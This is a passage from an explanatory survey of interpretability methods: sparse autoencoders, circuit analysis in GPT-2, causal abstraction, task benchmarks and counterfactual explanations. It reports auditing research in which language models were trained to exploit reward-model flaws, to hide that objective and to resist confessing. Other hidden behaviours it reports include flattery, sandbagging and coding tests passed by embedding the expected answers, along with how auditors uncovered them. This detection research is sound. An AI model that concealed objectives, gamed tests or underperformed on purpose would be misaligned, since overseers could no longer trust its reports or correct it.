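In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Those three found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest.

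Differences in feature frequency explain part of this gap. By the formula for these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by finding only those. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The features TopK missed were therefore mostly very rare, and the rarest occurred about once in 300,000 inputs. But rarity alone can't explain why the other three designs failed, because they also failed when every feature was equally common.

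The test assumes that features are fixed, independent directions that add together. Real features may be related to one another, or may not be single directions. In GPT-2, for example, the days of the week form a circle. For features like these, recovering 3,200 separate directions would be the wrong goal.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that if a method fails in a simple setting, it will do worse in a harder one. They also ran the four designs on another benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on the sparsity, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the others. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the features being independent, but the benchmark still has a known list of true features to recover.

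### Trained and partly random SAEs

For real language models, nobody has such a list, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether high scores require an SAE to learn its dictionary. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had partly random components:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
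- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs activate each latent most, while the threshold and the decoder learn.

Most of the tests used one layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues tested probing, or how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession. They also tested editing, or how well the latents can be used to change one fact without changing others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

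The best partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single version achieved all three scores, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
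| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than partly random ones at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. But the margins on probing and editing were often small, and a researcher who saw only a partly random SAE's score might well take it as evidence of real features.

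Guessing scores 0.5 on probing and on the interpretability test. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5. On one Llama layer, a frozen SAE explained none of the variance but still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. The similar editing scores on that layer mainly show that the test barely distinguishes a working SAE from a useless one.

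### How much a partly random SAE can learn

These SAEs are less random than the word "frozen" suggests, because a soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its start. Turning that far can give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to the start, while two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn to point partly towards a real feature.

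Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within any latent's allowed range, which all but rules out close matches. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps a latent's similarity with a perpendicular feature at 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial alignment may therefore help, but it probably doesn't account for most of the score.

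A bigger reservation is that the encoder can still learn in both decoder tests. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder decides. A latent can therefore respond reliably to expressions of kindness even if its direction in the decoder is random. Freezing the encoder is a harsher test and shows a clearer difference, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, perhaps because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some will match a concept by luck.

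Another possible defence is that SAEs spread each feature across several latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' recurring regions fit this idea. When Korznikov and colleagues let the probe use five latents instead of one, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.85 and the best partly random SAE scored 0.80. They add that this defence would undermine the usual practice of labelling and changing latents one at a time, which seems right.

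TopK's success on artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions came close to the trained one. Either the artificial data are a poor model of a real network, or the scores for real networks don't reflect TopK's advantage. Without an agreed target for real networks, we can't tell which from these results. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, rather than SAEs themselves, and suggest that new designs should have to beat the partly random versions.

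### Useful latents and complete lists

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues also think SAEs may be useful without finding canonical units. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, instead of assuming that the network works at the level where a method finds something.

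This defence works for claims that a model has a feature, but not for claims that it lacks one. Suppose a company wants to know whether its language model represents the fact that it is lying. If an SAE has a latent that seems to respond to lies, the company can test it on new lies and true statements, and it doesn't matter whether other dictionaries contain the same latent. But if the SAE has no such latent, the company can't conclude that the model lacks the feature. Another run might have found it, a larger dictionary might have included it, or several more specific latents might have absorbed it.

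## Circuits: when an account of a mechanism is the right one

To explain how a network turns its internal features into an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a given behaviour, and try to work out what each piece does. Even a complete list of the features wouldn't explain this. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by interfering with it, but many different circuits may pass the same test.

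### How researchers find a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 Small adds the missing name to unfinished sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is Mary, and the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

Two kinds of experiment do most of the work. Ablation switches a component off, and patching replaces its activity with its activity on a different input. The components here are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them. To find the ones that matter, Wang and colleagues took these steps:

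1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Run the original again, but replace what one head sends directly to the output with what it sent for the other version.
3. Measure how much Mary's lead over John changes.
4. Repeat this for every head, then look for earlier heads that influence the important ones, and so on back towards the input.

Replacing any of three late heads greatly reduced Mary's lead over John. These heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Some earlier heads detect that John appears twice, and others stop the copying heads from attending to him. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the remaining one.

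The circuit was judged by three criteria: it should do the task as well as the whole model, include every component the model uses for the task, and include nothing irrelevant. It did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest tests. The account also leaves out the model's other main components, its MLP layers, although the model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is switched off.

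### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Circuit research is the core of mechanistic interpretability, a term that has no settled meaning either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it: explaining a network through its causal mechanisms, any study of a network's internals, work by one particular community of researchers, and all interpretability research. Some researchers want to restrict the term further, to explanations that give a complete causal path from input to output.

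Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires explanations to be falsifiable. This requirement is useful because a translation could be easy to understand and still be wrong.

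### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

When they ran each circuit without the rest of the network, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

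A single neuron can be read in two ways because its activity is a number, and somebody has to decide which values count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 3 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. A second neuron's activity is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network computes XOR by subtracting the second activity from the first, which gives 3 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

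If any activity above 0.5 counts as on, the first neuron computes "at least one", and the last step removes the case where both inputs are 1. If the cut-off is 2, the first neuron already computes "exactly one", and the last step only passes the answer on. Both readings fit all four inputs, but they differ on which step excludes the case where both inputs are 1.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

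When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some may differ by only a connection or two. But the two XOR algorithms are substantively different accounts of what the network computes.

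### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

The same thing can happen in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do the Mary and John task with all the others set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. GPT-2 gave the right name every time with either set. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

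Chen and colleagues then found 20 such sets, with less and less in common. They also found one with just three connections, and the search could still find a good set when any one of the three was excluded.

They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways the model does the task. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The search picks, from about 32,500 connections, whichever ones produce the right answer, so it may assemble a working circuit that the intact model never uses that way. Either way, a circuit's success on the task isn't enough to show that it is *the* circuit.

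### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define when an algorithm describes a network. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

For example, an algorithm for the Mary and John task could have one variable that records whether the names come in the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB (Mary, John, Mary, John). To test it, researchers run the network on an ABBA sentence but replace the activations that supposedly hold this variable with those from an ABAB sentence. The algorithm's answer then changes from Mary to John, and the network's answer should change too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two answers agree.

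A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first re-express the activations in new coordinates. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the definition becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function, because every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions.

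The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose new activations that make the network give that answer, so the map does nearly all of the computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. With a flexible map, the ABBA algorithm matched language models with random weights 100% of the time, even though these models had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task.

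Two further results suggest how to make the test more informative. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. They are also the right choice only if the network stores the variable linearly, and some networks store some concepts in other ways. Researchers therefore need to report which maps they allowed, just as they need to report the neighbourhood used for a LIME explanation.

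### Three levels of causal claim

Another approach keeps the tests but limits what people may conclude from them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

**Association** concerns what occurs together. If a pattern of activity in a layer predicts refusals, people can decode refusal from that layer, but the model may not use the pattern. **Intervention** concerns what happens when somebody changes the activity. If refusals become more or less common, the activity affects refusal under the conditions tested, though other parts of the model may affect it too. **Counterfactual** claims concern a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a harmful request it answered if its activity had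 been different. These claims need an explicit causal model of how the parts depend on one another and what stays fixed.

The last two are harder to separate than they seem. A network with fixed weights does the same computation every time, so rerunning a prompt with one activation changed seems to answer a counterfactual question about that activation. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the model had represented the request as harmful, because that also requires knowing which activity represents harmfulness.

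Evidence at any level can also fit several explanations, so calling something "the" circuit requires ruling out the alternatives. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases are excused. Language models did most of the grading, and their grades agreed only moderately. The study graded only the wording of claims, so it doesn't show how many of the findings are wrong.

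The circuit for Mary and John does well on this scheme at the first two levels:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The copying heads favour the name they attend to | attention and output correlate at above 0.81 | supported (association) |
| These heads help produce the answer | patching them reduces Mary's lead | supported for the sentences tested (intervention) |
| The model can't do without them | backup heads take over when they are switched off | not supported |
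| This is the only circuit for the task | Chen and colleagues found 20 sets of connections that work | not supported |
| The same circuit handles other wordings | the tests used 15 sentence templates | doubtful |

The last grade is "doubtful" because *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits fell into groups by sentence format. In GPT-2, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the two people's roles. Wang and colleagues themselves reported the backup heads and didn't claim that their account was complete, so the lower grades apply mainly when people cite it as the whole mechanism.

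### What a component does

Even a well-supported intervention may not show what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs).

Self-repair makes relevance hard to interpret. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to Mary's lead over John. If backup heads add 1.5 points once it is ablated, the lead falls by only 0.5, and the head looks much less important than it was.

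An ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what that region does.

Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a role by stating the proposed operation and predicting what else should follow from it, including what should stay the same. Wang and colleagues did some of this. If the three heads copy whatever name they attend to, they should do so for names in general. Wang and colleagues calculated from the heads' weights that they would put the name among the five most likely next words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is better evidence of copying than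 a drop in Mary's lead, which many other operations could explain.

### Networks with known parts

Researchers can also build networks whose workings they know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output is exactly the sum of eight known directions, so researchers can check whether other methods find the correct ones.

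This let them compare two methods. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the layer's output, found directions with an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. The transcoder is therefore better at recovering these neurons, but ordinary language models may not be made of such neat units.

A set of neurons that nearly reproduces a model's output may not be the whole circuit, or the only one that works. Korznikov and colleagues studied how a model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". They found 11 MLP neurons that kept "eat" at 95% of its usual probability when all the other MLP neurons were turned off. When only those 11 were turned off, "eat" still had 20% of its usual probability, so other neurons could also contribute. They found the 11 by ablation, the usual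 method, which doesn't rule out a different set that works as well.

Other testbeds do specify the whole mechanism, because their designers write a program and convert it into a network. A method fails if it can't recover the program. Chen and colleagues object that such tests assume only one correct answer, so a method that finds a different working circuit gets a lower score.

### Can several accounts be right?

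One reply is that a network doesn't need a single correct explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and accept that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

Explanations at different levels can also be compatible. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. "It drops the repeated name" could then be true of many models, each with its own list of heads. Two different lists might both be right for one model if it has two sets of heads that do the same job.

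This reply doesn't cover rival explanations at the same level. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and amount of detail, and still found two algorithms for one network. When such rivals predict different results for an intervention, researchers can test them by carrying it out. In the invented XOR network, suppose both inputs are 1 and somebody switches off the second neuron. If the first neuron computes "at least one", the output should jump from 0 to 3, because nothing removes the case where both are 1. If it computes "exactly one", the output should stay at 0. The actual output is 1, which is closer to the second prediction but matches neither.

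## Scoring explanation methods by a task

Some researchers test whether an explanation method helps people do a job, without asking which account of a network is correct. They leave "explanation" undefined and compare scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues want both better definitions and more tests of how useful explanations are for tasks such as debugging and auditing. Users' own impressions are a poor substitute for these tests. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly, and the same share said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

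Suppose the bank wants to find wrongly recorded loan applications. Its analysts could plant 100 errors among 10,000 records and count how many are in the first 500 records each method flags. They can count them only because they know which records they changed. If an explanation method finds 60, it is useful only if a simple baseline, such as flagging unusual values, finds fewer. For a fair comparison, both methods also need the same data. If only one gets 50 examples of known errors to learn from, its higher score may just reflect those examples.

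### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Since 2025, several groups have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in this way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) sets two tasks. In detection, a method must determine whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make a language model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. Many steering methods add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, and an SAE latent can supply that direction.

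Wu and colleagues used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from machine-written labels of existing latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

The detection score is the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

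| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier of activations) | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
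| SAE latent with the matching label | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | yes | 0.914 | – |

Unequal access to data explains most of the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, but their steering didn't improve. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, so doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

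Some of the steering failures came from bad labels and weak latents. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". It measured how much of each post activated a latent and how well this predicted each tag. It kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, considering only latents that seemed likely to affect the model's output.

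On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting still did better. Latents picked at random, with their original labels, did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found. The comparison with LoRA slightly favors the latents, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts and the forum tags were simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts. The steered answers included the requested concept nearly as well as the prompted ones, so the remaining gap probably came mostly from the steered answers being less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

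### Stronger baselines, smaller gains

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs might help with detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page. They expected SAEs to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test examples, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

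Their main test simulates choosing between tools. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the list. Picking the winner on the test data would have unfairly favoured SAEs, because one of the many SAE probes might have scored best by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAEs made no meaningful difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on mislabelled data and on eight tasks with unfamiliar test examples. The SAE probes generally did worse.

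They also found that a weak baseline can easily mislead. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that gather information from a whole text instead of only its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Once they let the baseline gather information from the whole text too, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. A blog post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared after a hard search for a better baseline.

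### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of kinds not in the training set. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked for synonyms of words in a dangerous request.

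An ordinary linear probe had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE latents couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The original SAEs also lost some relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe trained on their reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations themselves.

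Smith and colleagues then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing related models and studying models that reason in writing before they answer. They based this decision partly on results from Wu and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and others. They kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful in some situations.

Smith and colleagues argue for judging interpretability by tasks because nobody has a list of a model's true features. They doubt that such a list exists, and many goals don't require one. To find out whether a model is faking good behaviour, for example, someone needs an account good enough to answer that question. Nobody can yet measure progress on that goal directly, so researchers need an easier proxy task. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability, that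 others cared about, and that had a strong baseline. They reason that if SAEs will eventually help with the ambitious goals, SAEs should already let people do something new. A failure is also useful, because the task can then be used to test later designs.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from the proxy to the goal. Researchers can easily collect harmful requests and train a probe on them, but they have few reliable examples of a model secretly deceiving people. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks interpretability will be most valuable where people lack data that isolate the problem. For example, a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies may rely on gender. Someone who recognises the latents for gender can switch them off without labelled examples that separate gender from occupation. But deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts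 that this makes the example less impressive.

### Finding a planted objective

Auditing contests come closer to the real goal, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model imitates human ratings to score another model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five too. They also trained it to hide its objective.

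Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The decisive step was to discover the invented documents, or what the model had learned from them:

| Team | Access | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | model, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | model, training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | conversation with the model only | not found after 14 | not found after 70 |

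Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than SAEs. The team without SAEs needed more time than one team that had them and less than the other. The first two teams had started as one, and the organisers split them after a single auditor found the answer in 90 minutes. Team 3 succeeded partly by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Its auditors began an answer with a supposedly private note about what the model should avoid mentioning, and some continuations mentioned reward models.

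The fastest auditor gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE latents were active. One of them responded to text about flaws in reward models. An auditor could also have found documents about these flaws quickly without an SAE. When Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used the same sentence to search the training data for passages with similar meanings, one of the invented documents came 20th, although only one in 10,000 documents in that data was about the flaws. The search used a small, separate model and did not use the internals of the model under investigation.

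SAEs did better when the auditor had only examples of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. Searching with these examples usually failed, but the active latents could still lead to the documents. The researchers ran this comparison after the contest, when they already knew the answer, so it doesn't show that a real auditor would have thought to try this approach.

Human contests are hard to repeat, because auditors can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers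 ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many pieces of unfinished text for the target to continue outside its usual chat format. Similar tools reached 51.6% by generating many prefilled answers and 53.2% by generating imagined user messages. SAEs provided little benefit on any group of models. One method of steering models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

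SAEs did help with some behaviours. On one model whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that generated many prompts, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

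### What a score shows about the model

A tool can score well even though its explanation is wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one latent identified text about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", would have misled anyone who believed it.

Another latent had the more accurate label "mentions of living rooms", and it detected such mentions in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. The label suggests a concept that doesn't depend on language, and the English test alone could not show that this was false.

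A method may score well without using the model's internals. In AxBench, counting words, which doesn't use Gemma's activations, detected concepts almost as well as the best-chosen latents. A document search succeeded in the auditing contest, so it is similarly unclear what the SAE revealed about the model there.

Steering gives better evidence, because it changes the model's computation. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers raised a latent labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal activity. The model's answer to a question about the best way to get to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. This supports the label, but such extreme activity may not show what the latent does in normal use. When Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with Llama 3.1, steering worked in some cases,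 but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

A true account can also get a low score. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not make probes work better on unfamiliar data. Suppose a model has separate features for weapons, drugs, fraud and 50 other dangers, and an SAE identifies them all correctly. No single latent would detect every harmful request, and a probe with 20 latents would miss many of them. Smith and colleagues list something similar among the possible reasons for their own result, but add that it is still a problem for the method if good SAEs don't isolate the concepts people need.

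An explanation method can score poorly because of how its user works with it. One AuditBench model secretly wrote code that passed tests by including the expected answers. The SAE showed directly relevant latents, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have scored higher with the same SAE.

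### Results on other models

Scores also vary between models. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at one layer of the smaller Gemma, close to prompting's 0.698. On the larger Gemma, ReFT-r1 scored no more than 0.63, while prompting scored about 1.07.

The AuditBench results depended even more on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded on 22.2% of runs with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. On this harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that develops a bad objective by itself.

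Different kinds of hidden behaviour may also need different tools. In an auditing contest at Britain's AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another tried ten ways of detecting this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify the underperforming models, although methods that used only outputs had done best in AuditBench.

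### Hypotheses about data

SAEs have done well at suggesting things for people to check. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only the harmless ones contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a useful latent that responded mainly to punctuation, because AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

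Another latent helped find errors in a well-known collection of sentences that people had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. It repeatedly activated on sentences that were labeled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label on 25%.

These uses don't require the latent to be a real feature of the model. As with LIME and the word "Posting", the method provided a lead, and people confirmed it by looking at the data. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could identify the same problems using logistic regression. But an SAE has the practical advantage of separating many possible patterns at once, with ready-made labels that people can look up.

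Smith and colleagues think that if they had used only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks without reading through the prompts. They removed this and other accidental patterns from the data before comparing the methods, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed it.

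## Counterfactual and logical explanations: what a stated definition makes possible

Task scores let researchers compare explanation methods without defining "explanation". Counterfactual and logical methods start from a definition. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change the model's output. A logical explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the output, or a minimal set that could be changed to get a different output. Because these definitions don't depend on the method used to find an explanation, a method's answer can be wrong.

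### The nearest approval

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, with European data-protection law in mind. For a refused applicant with features x, the explanation is the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5 and x′ ∈ A

where d measures the distance between two applications, 0.5 is the bank's pass mark, and A is the set of applications that count as possible.

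The transparent loan formula from earlier was score = 0.9 − 0.6 × (debt ratio) − 0.1 × (late payments). Our applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments, scores 0.40, and so needs another 0.10. Lowering the debt ratio to 0.33 would be enough, and so would having one late payment fewer. Which change is smaller depends on d:

| How d measures a change | Nearest approval |
|---|---|
| Number of features changed | a tie between the two |
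| Sum of changes, with 0.1 of debt ratio equal to one late payment | one late payment fewer |
| Sum of changes, with 0.2 of debt ratio equal to one late payment | debt ratio of 0.33 |
| Straight-line distance, with 0.1 of debt ratio equal to one late payment | debt ratio of 0.46 and 1.26 late payments |

Nobody can have 1.26 late payments. If A allows only whole numbers, the last answer becomes one late payment fewer.

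Once the bank has stated d and A, anyone who can run the model can test the bank's answer. If the bank says a debt ratio of 0.40 would be enough, the formula gives 0.46, so the claim is false. If the bank says 0.30, the formula gives 0.52, so the applicant would get the loan, but the change is larger than necessary. With a neural network, a program may have to search for the nearest approval and may stop too early, but another program can show that it did by finding a nearer one. SHAP scores can't be checked this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they can be no better than guessing at showing which way to move a feature.

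### Changes that a person can make

The applicant can't take a late payment off the record. If A keeps late payments at two, every distance d that grows with the size of the change gives the same answer, a debt ratio of 0.33. In this example, stating what the person can change removes the dispute over d.

But that restriction suits only someone who wants advice. Suppose the bank has mistakenly recorded another customer's late payment on the applicant's file. The applicant then needs to hear that one fewer late payment would have secured the loan, because that is a reason to check the record. People who want to challenge a decision therefore need a different A from people who want to know what to do next.

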